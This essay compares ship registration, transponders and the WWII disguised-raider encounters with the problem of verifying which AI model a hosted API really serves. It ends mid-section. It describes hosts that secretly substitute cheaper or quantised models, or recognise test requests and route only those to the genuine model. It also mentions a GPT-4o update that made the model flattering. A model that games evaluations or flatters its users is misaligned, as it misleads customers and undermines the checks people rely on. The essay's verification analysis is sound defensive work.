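# Ship registration and transponders as a model for verifying which AI model is actually deployed

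## How ships are identified, and what there is to verify about an AI system

Through ship registration, a country gives a ship its nationality and keeps an official record of it. Together with a permanent number and a radio transponder, registration lets ports, coast guards, lenders and other ships work out which vessel they are dealing with. AI models have no system this elaborate. A customer who buys access to a model over the internet sends a request to a model name and gets text back, and the name is often the only evidence of what produced the text. The maritime system might offer a design for checking that name, but this is an analogy still to be tested rather than an established programme, and ships differ from software in ways that could make the comparison fail.

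### Flag, number and transponder

The country that registers a ship is its flag state, and that country's law governs the ship at sea. *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, summarises the basic rules, which come from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Each state sets its own conditions for entry in its ship register, the official record of a ship, its owner and its particulars, and must exercise effective control over the ships that fly its flag. Some states accept only ships with ties to the country through ownership or crew, while others run open registries for foreign owners. No binding international rules cover the registration process, so the quality of a record depends a good deal on who keeps it.

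A ship keeps its IMO number even if its flag, name or owner changes. IMO introduced the seven-digit number in 1987, partly to prevent fraud. It became compulsory in 1996 for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage and cargo ships of at least 300 (gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume). A private company, S&P Global Market Intelligence, issues all the numbers free of charge. The number goes into the ship's certificates, and owners must mark it permanently on the hull or superstructure.

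The transponder is part of the Automatic Identification System (AIS) and automatically sends a ship's identity, type, position, course and speed to other ships, aircraft and shore stations. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, all passenger ships must carry one, as must other ships of 300 gross tonnage and above on international voyages and cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and above on domestic voyages. Crews must keep it running at all times, with narrow exceptions. Each position report includes the ship's nine-digit radio identity, the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI). IMO's performance standard for the equipment lists the IMO number, name, call sign and dimensions separately as "static" data.

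*Unmasked* (Boling, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) divides a ship's identity into three kinds: registered, digital and physical. The study, by the American security research nonprofit C4ADS, examines how North Korean smuggling networks disguise ships. Registered identity is everything on file under the IMO number, including flag, MMSI, dimensions and past owners. Owners and operators report some of it themselves; flag registries, governments and classification societies (bodies that certify a ship's construction and condition) supply the rest. Digital identity is whatever the AIS transponder sends. Physical identity is what an observer can see or measure: paint, hull design, deck layout, length and breadth. Satellites photograph ships, and enthusiasts on shore upload pictures of them, though for some vessels the pictures are years old or do not exist.

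Investigators get most of their leads by comparing the three. If a crew paints a new name on the hull or reprograms the transponder to send another ship's MMSI, the ship no longer matches its registered particulars, and a quick search of a maritime database may expose it. Two ships that send the same MMSI at the same time also attract attention. The comparison gets much harder when the record is false. Boling and colleagues found at least 11 ships involved in identity laundering, in which operators obtain a genuine IMO number for a ship that does not exist and use it to hide a real ship's history.

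### How a model reaches its user

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine, together with the model's architecture, how it responds. Some developers keep the weights private, while others publish them, which makes the model "open-weight" and lets anyone run a copy.

Few users run a large model themselves. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K2, an open-weight model whose official guide lists 16 GPUs (the processors that do the computing) as the smallest deployment for long inputs. So a host, which may be the developer or an unrelated company, runs the model and answers requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another.

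Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, distinguish four such arrangements. With a public API, the host controls everything behind the interface. In a private deployment, common in finance, healthcare and government, the customer controls or audits the machines. In an intermediated deployment, a reseller or gateway forwards requests and states which model receives them. In a decentralised deployment, different parties run different parts of the model. Intermediated deployments can involve many companies. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, sampled 165 models through a single aggregator, OpenRouter, and the answers came from 53 hosts.

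Wu and colleagues treat the model name in such a service as a claim. It is not an attestation, which is a statement signed by a chip about the software and data loaded on the machine. Asking the model directly helps little. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several models about their size and numerical precision, and fewer than 5% of the answers were right. They also found that an instruction hidden from the user could often make a model give another developer's name.

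A customer of a hosted model has the model's name, which corresponds to a ship's broadcast in the terms C4ADS uses, and sometimes the developer's documentation, which corresponds to a ship's record. The weights in the host's memory are the closest equivalent to the hull, but the customer cannot see them.

### Developer, version, configuration

A model name bundles together three claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

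One claim to verify is who developed the model. Some models reach the market with no developer named. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes services where users made about 300 attempts to get such models to identify themselves and received no credible answer. The paper notes that who is behind a model affects the terms on which the company keeps a customer's data and the risk of depending on that company. A brand can also mislead. Bruckner found that a flagship model sold under a proprietary brand gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This similarity does not establish where the model came from, but a customer would want it explained.

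A narrower question is which version of a model is running, meaning which weights and from which date. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o oddly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name GPT-4o did not change. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. They also describe a more serious case from the end of 2025, when reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in Europe and the United States responded, but it remains unclear which version had produced the images and which version later replaced it.

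Configuration covers everything around the weights that changes behaviour, including the system prompt (standing instructions normally hidden from the user), the sampling settings for how the model picks its words, the filters, the tools, the routing of requests and the numerical precision. It can change without a new version. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5, which altered the model's answers when the company suspected that someone was using them to train a competing model. Researchers objected that such changes could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible switch to an older model (WinBuzzer, 2026).

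A dated model name is meant to fix the version, but the configuration can still change. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to a May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o 11,600 times over two months. The code that OpenAI returns to identify its backend configuration took 37 different values. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, so some differences may be trivial.

Researchers disagree about when a change in configuration makes a different model. The dispute is usually about quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. This saves memory and computing time but slightly changes the output. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) defines identity as a model's family and size, so a quantised copy keeps its identity. Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed quantised copy as a substitute. A host serving such a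 copy could therefore pass the first test and fail the second. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by listing the parts of the claim separately: family, version, precision, serving settings, and API behaviour, such as how it formats calls to tools.

Zhou and colleagues offer a definition that does without labels. For every request x in an agreed workload, they require

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

Here M(x) is the range of answers the contracted model would give to x, with their probabilities, and S(x) is the same for the service actually running. D is a measure of distance that the parties write into the contract, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. A separate condition requires the bill to match the computation used. The definition handles quantisation sensibly, because a quantised copy passes only if its answers stay close enough to the original's. But it doesn't test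 the claim about who developed the model. A company that sells someone else's open-weight model under its own brand could serve exactly the model in the contract, with a distance of zero, and still be lying about who made it.

### Why a claim may be false

An AI system's answers can get worse without anyone intending it. Between August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers, which the company traced to three separate bugs. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, The Decoder reported, and Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This account comes from Anthropic itself, and customers could not tell from the bad answers whether the cause was a bug or a cheaper model.

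A host may also want to save money, which it can do in many ways without changing the model's name. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists smaller models at busy times, quantised weights, skipped layers, a shorter context window (the amount of text the model can take into account), a reduced budget for reasoning, and stored answers to similar earlier requests. If the host does any of these only occasionally, customers cannot detect it from the text alone. Cai and colleagues describe the simplest form of this model substitution, in which a customer pays for Llama-3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters, and gets the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. They note that a host might do this merely to balance its load. It is hard to say how often hosts do it deliberately. In Bruckner's survey, 10 of 34 pairs of hosts offering the same named model differed by more than the range he had set for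 impostors, but differences in serving software can also cause hosts to differ.

Deliberate impersonation goes further, because the seller may have no access at all to the model it claims to offer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not offer them. The team found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services. The team tested 24 endpoints (individual model connections) at three services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the shadow services. Zhang and colleagues note that this does not establish what the operators intended. A reseller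 may itself have been misled by its supplier.

A host's declaration is false if it serves a different model from the one it declares, but changing models doesn't undermine verification if the host announces the change. For example, Anthropic redirects some flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 to its Opus models, and intends the user to see the switch.

A verification design must account for the cause of that gap, because the cause determines how hard the host will try to evade testing. If the cause is a bug, nobody is trying to evade the test. But a host that saves money on ordinary traffic has an incentive to recognise test requests and send those to the real model. Wu and colleagues place this tactic at the most adversarial end of their classification. The maritime equivalent is the German raider of the world wars, a warship disguised as a merchant vessel.

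### The argument in five premises

If the maritime system is to serve as a model for AI, five things have to hold:

1. A permanent identifier can attach to a stable part of the thing. At sea this is the IMO number and the hull.
2. An accountable body keeps a true record under that identifier, as the flag state is supposed to do in its register.
3. The thing announces its identity while in use, as a ship does through AIS.
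4. Others can check the announcement against something its operator does not control, such as a satellite photograph of the ship.
5. Someone has the power to inspect, and operators have reason to comply. A ship without a credible registration has trouble getting the insurance and finance it needs to trade.

One premise can fail while the others still appear to hold. After a successful laundering operation, the numbers on the hull, in the broadcast and in the database all match, but the record is false. For AI, the difficulty appears first in the fourth premise. A port official can measure a ship directly, but, as Ristea and Mavroudis describe it, someone checking a hosted model from outside has only the model's outputs, whatever metadata the host chooses to attach, and public documents. The host controls both the outputs and the metadata.

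## Disguised German raiders and the checks that exposed them

Between 1940 and 1943, disguised German raiders attacked Allied shipping across the world's oceans. When an Allied cruiser met an unknown ship, the cruiser's captain had to judge whether it had given its real name. The unknown ship's crew controlled most of the evidence, as the host of an AI model does. These encounters are well documented and include both checks that worked and checks that failed.

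There were never many raiders. The Admiralty's *Actions with Enemy Disguised Raiders 1940-1941* (1942), a confidential British naval history, lists seven. By the end of 1941 Axis raiders had sunk two warships and 618,108 tons of merchant shipping, about 7.3% of all shipping lost. *The War at Sea 1939-1945* (Roskill, 1957), the official British history, counts another 31 merchant ships sunk between January 1942 and October 1943, when an American submarine sank the last raider.

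### Copying a merchant ship

Germany converted its raiders from merchant ships, so the hulls already looked right. Kormoran, formerly the freighter Steiermark, had a black hull, a black funnel, a buff superstructure and a Dutch flag in November 1941. The crew carried a false second funnel and extra masts but, according to the Admiralty history, did not use them because the ship's shape already looked Dutch enough. Hinged flaps hid the guns. The Strategist's *HMAS Sydney’s unknown sailor identified, but mysteries remain* (2021) describes constant drills to train the gunners to drop the disguise and open fire within six seconds.

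A raider usually copied a particular ship, including its name, flag and signal letters. The signal letters were a public call sign, which crews hoisted as flags and other ships could look up in a book. The captain had little say in the choice of disguise, because the German High Command issued each raider with a list before it sailed, as Winter (1999) explains in *Inquiry into the loss of HMAS Sydney*. The names helped a raider get close to its victims. They also served as a private code, so the High Command would know which raider was in trouble if a distress call went out under one of them.

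German raiders posed as both neutral and Allied ships. In 1940 Atlantis sailed as the Soviet ship Kim and then as the Japanese Kasii Maru, when neither country was at war with Britain. Atlantis also posed as the Norwegian Tamesis and the Dutch Abbekerk, Pinguin as the Norwegian Tamerlane, and Kormoran as the Dutch Straat Malakka. Germany had occupied Norway and the Netherlands in 1940, but much of their merchant shipping kept sailing for the Allies. An Allied disguise had a drawback, because British authorities tracked Allied ships and gave many of them a secret sign for identifying themselves.

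An encounter with an Italian raider in February 1941 shows how the British checks were supposed to work. The cruiser Leander, of the New Zealand Division, sighted a suspicious ship in the Indian Ocean and ordered it to show its colours. The crew raised the red ensign, the flag of British merchant ships. Leander's captain then ordered them to hoist their signal letters, and after five minutes they hoisted GJYD, which appeared in neither of the cruiser's two reference books. He sent the secret challenge and got no reply. When he ordered the ship to stop, the crew raised an Italian flag and opened fire. Leander sank the ship, a converted banana freighter called R.A.M.B.1, within the hour. Any crew could raise a red ensign, but false signal letters had to match a real entry in the reference books, and a crew could answer the challenge correctly only if they knew the secret reply.

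*The HMAS Sydney* (Nicholson, 2000), by a former director of communications in the Australian navy, explains how the challenge worked. The Admiralty had given each British Commonwealth merchant ship a secret four-letter call sign in a sealed envelope, and in December 1940 it began using these signs to check identities. A warship signalled the middle two letters, and the merchant ship had to answer with the outer two. The real Straat Malakka's sign was IIKP, so the challenge was IK and the correct answer was IP.

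The scheme had two weaknesses. Dutch ships did not join it until 1 June 1941, so some could not answer a challenge. Each ship's sign also stayed the same, so anyone who saw one complete exchange knew all four letters. Nicholson writes that raiders collected signs by challenging their own victims and noting the replies.

### HMAS Sydney and Kormoran

On 19 November 1941 the Australian cruiser Sydney met the German raider Kormoran about 120 nautical miles off Western Australia. Sydney was returning to Fremantle after escorting a troopship towards Singapore. Nobody on Sydney survived, so the account of the encounter comes from the German crew.

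Kormoran's captain, Theodor Detmers, turned west into the sun and tried to get away. According to The Canberra Times' *Sydney had good reason to close in on ship*, the inquiry into the loss heard that this broke the recognition procedure for merchant ships. Sydney followed, and its signallers repeatedly asked Kormoran for its letters. The Germans hoisted PKQJ, the public letters of Straat Malakka, but placed the flags between the funnel and the foremast, where the cruiser's crew could not read them. The Admiralty history suggests they chose that position to draw Sydney closer. Detmers' radio operators also broadcast a false alarm in Straat Malakka's name, reporting a suspicious ship.

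Sydney drew almost level with Kormoran, less than a mile away. The Western Australian Museum's *Battle with the HSK Kormoran* records the last signals between the ships. Sydney's signallers asked where the ship was bound, and the Germans answered "Batavia", now Jakarta. The Australians then hoisted IK, which in the ordinary international code was a warning to prepare for a cyclone. By the German account, nobody on Kormoran knew what the signal meant. Finally the Australians asked in plain language for the secret sign.

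Detmers could not give it. He replaced the Dutch flag with the German naval ensign and opened fire. The first shells hit Sydney's bridge, and a torpedo struck near the bow. Sydney's guns set Kormoran on fire, and the Germans later abandoned ship. About 318 of them survived. Sydney drifted away burning and sank during the night with all 645 men.

Sydney already had the information it needed to check the ship's identity, because it received the positions of friendly merchant ships twice a day. According to the NZ Herald, none was within 500 km. The real Straat Malakka had left Beira, in Mozambique, the same day.

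Searchers found both wrecks in 2008, and the Australian government appointed a former judge, Terence Cole, to investigate. The damage to the ships closely matched the German account. According to extracts in WA Museum's *The Cole Inquiry*, Cole concluded that Captain Joseph Burnett of Sydney had wrongly judged the ship innocent. As a result, Sydney's crew did not go to action stations, and the cruiser gave up its advantages in speed and gunnery. Burnett's only hard fact at the time was that no such ship should have been there. Because he also knew that a raider might be in the area, Cole called the decision "almost inexplicable", but he declined to find Burnett negligent.

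The historian Tom Frame disagrees with the verdict. According to The Strategist, he argues that Burnett probably thought he had caught a lightly armed supply ship. Such a ship might have been carrying Allied prisoners, which would have been a reason to board it rather than sink it from a distance. This would explain Sydney's approach, but no Australian witness could confirm it. There is also evidence that the lapse was partly habit. Cole noted three earlier encounters with suspect ships for which Sydney's logs did not record the crew going to action stations.

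### Whether Kormoran knew the secret sign

A rival explanation is that Burnett came close because Kormoran had passed the test. The Naval Historical Review's *Inquiry into the loss of HMAS Sydney by Joint Parliamentary Sub-committee* (1998) argued that Burnett must have been satisfied with the ship's identity, since he did not ask anyone ashore about it and called off his aircraft's flight. On this view, Detmers gave the correct reply to the challenge, and the survivors lied about it to protect a German intelligence success.

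According to Nicholson, Burnett knew the identification procedures well and had complained two months earlier about three merchant ships that failed to follow them. Kormoran had captured British codebooks in January 1941 and took on Straat Malakka's identity that July, soon after Dutch ships received their secret signs. Nicholson also reports that after publishing the official history, Roskill recorded that the Germans had held some of the signs. The Admiralty replaced the system in July 1942 because it believed the enemy had probably learned the signs. A draft order from 1944 warned that a correct reply was "not certain proof of innocence".

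Winter had read the war diaries of six raiders, including Kormoran's, and found no sign that any of them had used a secret call sign in this way. A captain who learned a ship's sign could not easily take on that ship's identity, because the High Command chose the disguises in advance. The interrogation of a Kormoran crewman, who was plainly puzzled by the letters IK, also persuaded Winter. The Review's contributor replied that prisoners would naturally deny such a thing, and that there was no proof either way.

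The evidence favours Winter. Nicholson's documents show that the secret signs were insecure in general, but none shows that Kormoran had this one. Cole found no reason to doubt the German account of the signals. The theory also makes the battle harder to explain, because Detmers had orders to avoid warships where he could, and if Burnett had accepted the reply, Kormoran might have been able to sail on without a fight.

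Even a missing reply might not have convinced Burnett that he had met an enemy, as the Australian parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade pointed out, drawing on Winter's work. Burnett could look up Straat Malakka's secret sign, but he could not tell whether the ship had ever received it. If Detmers knew the sign, he passed the challenge, and if he did not, his silence looked much like that of an honest Dutch ship. The plot would have exposed his false claim in either case.

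### HMS Devonshire and Atlantis

Three days later, in the South Atlantic, Captain R. D. Oliver of the British cruiser Devonshire handled a similar claim very differently. Devonshire's aircraft had reported a merchant ship, which was actually Atlantis, and Oliver went to investigate. He kept Devonshire moving at 26 knots and stayed between 12,000 and 18,000 yards away, out of torpedo range. The ship closely resembled a raider that the British already knew about, apart from fittings that a crew could easily move, such as ventilators.

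At 8:37 Oliver fired two salvos, one to each side of the ship, to make its crew either shoot back or abandon it. Three minutes later the Germans radioed that a warship was attacking the merchant ship Polyphemus. The alarm was slightly wrong, since it used groups of three Rs instead of four and left out the ship's signal letters. But Oliver could not rule out that the claim was true. The real Polyphemus looked similar and had reportedly been in the Spanish port of Bilbao two months earlier, so it could have reached the area.

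He ran two checks that did not depend on the other crew's word. At 9:05 he asked the naval commander for the South Atlantic whether this could be the real Polyphemus. He also asked his aircraft's crew what shape the ship's stern was. The real Polyphemus had a counter stern, which overhangs the water, and at 9:31 the airmen reported a rounded cruiser stern. The commander's answer, "No, repetition No," arrived at 9:34. Devonshire opened fire a minute later, and Atlantis sank at 10:16 without firing back.

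The enquiry took 29 minutes, and Oliver could wait that long because his distance protected him. The stern was good evidence because it is much harder to change at sea than a flag or a coat of paint.

In May 1941 the British cruiser Cornwall came under fire from a disguised German raider after its captain did not radio to check the ship's identity. The raider, Pinguin, was flying the signal letters of the Norwegian ship Tamerlane when Cornwall chased it in the Indian Ocean. Tamerlane was not on Cornwall's list of expected ships, but the captain kept radio silence, partly for fear that the enemy would locate him, and still thought he might be chasing a brave merchant captain who refused to stop. He let the distance fall below 12,000 yards, and Pinguin opened fire just as a fault stopped Cornwall's turrets from turning. Cornwall recovered and sank the raider. The Admiralty history records the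 later criticism that if he had reported what he saw, the regional commander could have told him that no friendly merchant ship was nearby.

In December 1941 the Admiralty sent its commanders a comparison of the three cases. Of the real ships, Tamerlane had not been in the region, Straat Malakka had been leaving Beira, and Polyphemus had been in New York. The Admiralty concluded that none of the disguises should have deceived a captain who trusted his information when it did not list a ship.

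### Doggerbank

Some disguises were better. In early 1941 Atlantis captured Speybank, a British ship owned by the Bank Line. The Germans turned it into a minelayer, renamed it Doggerbank and sent it to South Africa in January 1942 with 280 mines. It had several near-identical sister ships, so its crew could claim it was one of them without altering the hull.

According to Roskill, British forces questioned the ship three times in about two days in mid-March and let it go each time. An aircraft found it west of Cape Town, and the Germans gave the name of a sister ship, Levernbank. That night the cruiser Durban passed close by, apparently while the Germans were laying their mines, and Durban's crew accepted the same name. The next day the armed merchant cruiser Cheshire met the ship further south-east. The Germans now said it was Inverbank, another ship of the same line, and Cheshire's captain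 believed them.

Each check had a weakness that helped the Germans. Durban's signallers asked for the secret letters and got no answer, but the Admiralty history notes that silence was common. By Durban's estimate, only 25% of merchant ships answered this signal correctly. The sea was too rough to send a boarding party. The ship really was a Bank Line vessel, so its outline matched. Nobody asked headquarters about Inverbank. The real Inverbank was sailing from Montevideo to Freetown, while the false one claimed to be heading for Melbourne.

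Cheshire's crew had not been at action stations when their ship passed within about three miles of the minelayer. The British commander in the South Atlantic thought it might have been lucky that they did not send the secret challenge. If the minelayer had been an armed raider, a challenge it could not answer might have started a battle that Cheshire was unready to fight. Sydney's demand for the secret sign had started a battle that Sydney, too, was unready to fight.

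Doggerbank's mines sank or damaged several ships off South Africa. In March 1943, a German submarine came across Doggerbank near the Canary Islands, far from where the ship should have been. The crew misidentified it and sank it.

For checks on AI models, Doggerbank is a more troubling example than Kormoran. An inspector who compared Doggerbank with a picture of Levernbank would have found a good match, because the ships shared a design. Two models from the same family, or an original and a lightly altered copy, can also be hard to distinguish by their answers. A test that easily detects an unrelated model may be much less reliable at detecting a closely related one.

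### The Check-mate system

Roskill writes that these missed chances led the Admiralty to speed up work on Check-mate, a system that let a warship ask London to verify a suspicious ship's claim. Oliver had already used a version of it. The idea was simple, but it depended on the Admiralty knowing where every Allied merchant ship was. Otherwise it might reject an honest claim and cause a cruiser to sink a friendly ship. Building a worldwide system of reports and plots took a long time. Check-mate began in eastern waters in October 1942, spread to the rest of the world in May 1943 and became fully operational on 8 June.

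It worked in four steps:

1. Staff on shore estimated each day where every ocean-going merchant ship sailing outside a convoy should be.
2. A warship or aircraft that met an unknown ship compared it with a coded description and a register of silhouettes. The crew also checked their list of expected ships and asked for the secret signal.
3. If they were still unsure, they radioed the shore in plain language. The message began "EMERGENCY CHECK" and gave the ship's call letters, its claimed name and its position.
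4. Within a few minutes the shore replied with "MATE TRUE", meaning that the named ship could be there, "MATE FALSE", meaning that it could not, or "MATE DOUBTFUL", meaning that the crew should investigate further.

If the result was false, the captain could treat the ship as hostile. The reply came from a record that the suspect crew could not alter, so a good disguise and a captured codebook were no longer enough to pass the check. The system also made the navy less reliant on secret signs.

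A true result was weaker evidence, because it showed only that the claim was plausible. A raider could still pass if it resembled a ship that was nearby and its crew knew that ship's movements. The Germans looked for such information. According to Nicholson, their naval attaché in Tokyo confirmed to Detmers in October 1941 that the real Straat Malakka was in the Indian Ocean. But it was on the wrong side of the ocean, and Check-mate would have revealed the difference.

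A customer of a hosted AI model could make a similar check by asking the developer, rather than the host, whether the host has access to the model it is selling. This would catch a host that has no access, but not one that has access and sends only some requests to the real model.

### What a failed challenge was worth

Before Check-mate, captains often disregarded a failed challenge, partly because legitimate ships often failed too. Martin Brice, a historian of the ships that ran the Allied blockade, estimates that only about half of British ships answered correctly, and that foreign ships did worse. The lists of expected ships were also unreliable, with misspelled and outdated names.

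Some made-up numbers show the effect. Suppose that 1 unknown ship in 200 is a raider, that raiders fail the challenge 95% of the time, and that honest ships fail it 50% of the time. In 20,000 encounters there are 100 raiders and 19,900 honest ships. The challenge catches 95 of the raiders, but 9,950 honest ships fail as well. The chance that a ship which fails is a raider is therefore

95 / (95 + 9,950) ≈ 0.9%

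So more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false, even though the test catches nearly every raider. If better training and records cut the failure rate of honest ships to 2%, only 398 of them fail, and the chance that a ship failing the test is a raider rises to 95 / (95 + 398), or about 19%. The test is no better at catching raiders than before, so the whole gain comes from more honest ships answering properly.

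An estimate of one raider in 200 ships is probably too high. Roskill reports that Cape Town alone handled 290 Allied ships in May 1942, while only three raiders left German-controlled waters in the first half of that year. With fewer raiders, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes have different causes from those of the first. Suppose headquarters rejects the claims of 90% of raiders and mistakenly rejects those of 1% of honest ships. The table shows what happens if captains ask headquarters only about ships that have failed the challenge.

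| Checks failed | Raiders | Honest ships | Chance that the ship is a raider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge (50% of honest ships fail) | 95 | 9,950 | 0.9% |
| Challenge (2% of honest ships fail) | 95 | 398 | 19% |
| Challenge (50%), then headquarters | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |
| Challenge (2%), then headquarters | about 86 | about 4 | 96% |

These figures assume that honest ships failing the challenge are no more likely than other honest ships to be missing from the plot. In practice, a badly run or recently renamed ship might both fail the challenge and be missing from the plot.

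A correct answer was more informative than a failure. With the original numbers, 5 raiders and 9,950 honest ships pass, so the chance that a ship is a raider falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2,000 if it passes. A failure less than doubles the original chance. But a pass is this informative only while the call signs stay secret, which is why a leaked list of them would have done so much harm.

How a captain should respond to a failed check also depends on how much harm or wasted effort each response could cause. A 1% chance of meeting a raider is too low to justify sinking a ship, but it is high enough to justify keeping out of torpedo range and sending a radio message. Oliver started with precautions like these and fired to hit only after the reply came. Bigger responses to weak evidence could tie up many warships. In November 1941, a British tanker reported an attack by a surface raider,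 and ten British and American warships spent two days looking for it. There was no raider, and the attacker was probably a submarine.

The same calculation applies to statistical tests of hosted AI models. If honest hosts often fail because of harmless differences in their serving software, a failed test is weak evidence that a particular host is cheating. It may still be a good reason to ask the host for better evidence.

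### False colours and the exemption for warships

The raiders' false flags were legal because the law of naval warfare lets a warship fly another country's flag while it approaches or escapes, as long as it shows its own before it attacks. After the war, some people accused Kormoran's crew of breaking this rule. Cole rejected the accusation, finding that the German ensign was up before the first shot. Changing the flags took 8 to 15 seconds, so the rule gave Sydney's crew almost no time to react.

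A host that secretly serves the wrong model has no such legal permission and would normally be in breach of its contract. It also needs paying customers, so it has something to lose if a check exposes it. The German navy did not need the insurance, finance or access to Allied ports that encourage merchant owners to keep genuine papers, and it accepted the risk that its raiders would be sunk. The raiders are therefore an extreme test of identification.

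The raider cases predate both the IMO number and AIS, so they don't test permanent numbers or automatic broadcasts. British captains had to rely on appearances, lists and secrets, and a converted freighter could drop its old name before leaving port. A permanent number on the hull might have made that harder for an ordinary merchant ship, but IMO's numbering scheme still exempts warships. If a navy converted a freighter today, as Germany converted Steiermark, the ship would already have a number, but the scheme would not require its new crew to show it.

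## What makes it the same ship or the same model

Shipyards lengthen ships by cutting them in two and adding a section, and owners replace engines and convert vessels to new uses. A permanent number works only if everyone agrees which piece of the altered ship carries it. The first premise of the maritime analogy is that an AI system also has a stable part that an identifier could attach to.

### The hull around the engines

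S&P Global's *Ship Identification Number Scheme* assigns a ship's number to the whole hull, or the greater portion of it, that encloses the machinery space, where the engines are. If a yard cuts off a ship's bow and builds a new one, the part with the engine room keeps the number. The owner can also replace the engines without changing the number, because it belongs to the hull around them. IMO published almost the same wording on an older web page. Its current resolution and circular omit the rule, so the rule seems to rest on S&P Global's practice as the issuer of the numbers.

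A ship's number also stays the same when the ship changes type, and it is not given to another ship after deletion, according to IMO's *Implementation of resolution A.1215(34)* (2026). One ship built in Japan has had eight names and five flags under the number IMO 9176187. Companies and registered owners have their own numbers, which IMO (2025) merged into a single scheme with the ship numbers. A sale therefore changes the owner's number in the record but not the ship's.

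An IMO number is evidence that a ship is the same ship, but it is little evidence of the ship's condition. A converted ship keeps its number even if it now does an entirely different job. According to the circular, having a number also does not settle a ship's status, which depends on the certificates from its flag state.

The machinery space is a sensible place to attach an identification number because it is easy to find and expensive to replace. The obvious counterpart in an AI system is the weights, which hold most of what an expensive training run produced and normally stay the same from one request to the next. But unlike an engine room, weights are quick to copy and cheap to alter for anyone who has access to them.

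In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) mention the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after its owners have replaced every part. They ask the same about a model whose parts have all changed while its behaviour has not. They believe no objective cut-off exists, so regulators have to choose one. The shipping industry made a similar choice when it picked the engine room as the part that determines a ship's identity.

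### A check digit and a hash

The last digit of an IMO number is a check on the other six. Maritimafrica's *The IMO Ship Identification Number Scheme* works through the sum for IMO 9074729, multiplying the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2:

9×7 + 0×6 + 7×5 + 4×4 + 7×3 + 2×2 = 139

The total ends in 9, and so does the number. If a clerk swaps two digits and types 9047729, the total becomes 136 and the number fails. The check catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits, and 56 of the 63 ways to get a single digit wrong. It misses the other seven, such as typing 9094729, which gives a total of 149 that also ends in 9.

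A forger can do the same sum. The example number in IMO's resolution, IMO 8712345, fails the check because the total is 128, which requires a last digit of 8. Changing the 5 to an 8 makes it pass, whether or not any ship has the resulting number. A forger can also copy a real ship's number or obtain a genuine one by fraud.

A cryptographic hash is much stronger because it depends on the contents of the file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes about half of those bits. Nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its hash and be confident that the file is right if the hash matches the one the developer published. If the developer has also signed the weights, the signature is evidence of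 who published them.

Checking a model's hash works only for someone who has the model file. Customers of a hosted model don't have it, so the host can quote the published hash of a 405-billion-parameter model while running the 70-billion-parameter one, as easily as a shipowner can paint another ship's number on a hull.

### Hash, name or behaviour

Even with full access to the host's machines, a hash comparison rejects some copies that a customer would accept. Saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash without changing the model's answers. Quantisation changes nearly every stored number, and the new hash looks nothing like the old one, so the comparison cannot distinguish a faithful 8-bit copy from an unrelated model. Developers could publish a separate hash for each copy they approve. An auditor who has the original could also repeat the conversion and check whether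 it produces the same file.

The opposite error is to accept a system that has changed outside the file. The weights still match perfectly if the system has a new system prompt, weaker filters or different tools. Some methods of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) leave the original file unchanged and load a small set of extra weights beside it, so the main file still matches even though the model answers differently.

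A host could also hash the prompt, settings and serving software, but then every routine adjustment would create a new identity. Ristea and Mavroudis saw 37 backend codes in two months for one dated snapshot of GPT-4o. A customer notified of each change would probably stop reading the notices.

A version name is easier to use, but it permanently identifies one model only if the developer never points it at different weights. OpenAI changed the weights behind the name GPT-4o in April 2025, and Willison (2025) had noted an earlier update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that year. S&P Global never reassigns an IMO number to another ship, but no comparable body stops a developer from reassigning a model name. Identical models can also have different names, as when a company sells someone else's open-weight model under its own brand.

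Behaviour is closest to what customers care about. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing two models' ability profiles or their answers to individual questions. The individual answers contain more information, because two models that each get 80 out of 100 questions right could still differ on 40 of them if they fail entirely different questions. They also consider stand-ins that are easier to measure, such as the amount of computing or data used in fine-tuning, but researchers would first have to establish how well these predict a change in behaviour.

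A behavioural comparison can accept the wrong model if a closely related model gives similar answers, or if a fine-tuned copy differs only on subjects the test leaves out. It can reject the right model if someone has changed the sampling settings. It also provides no direct evidence of who developed the model.

The table shows the expected results of two of the comparisons for some common changes, assuming the checker can see the weights in use. It omits the version name because the name would match in every row unless someone chose to change it.

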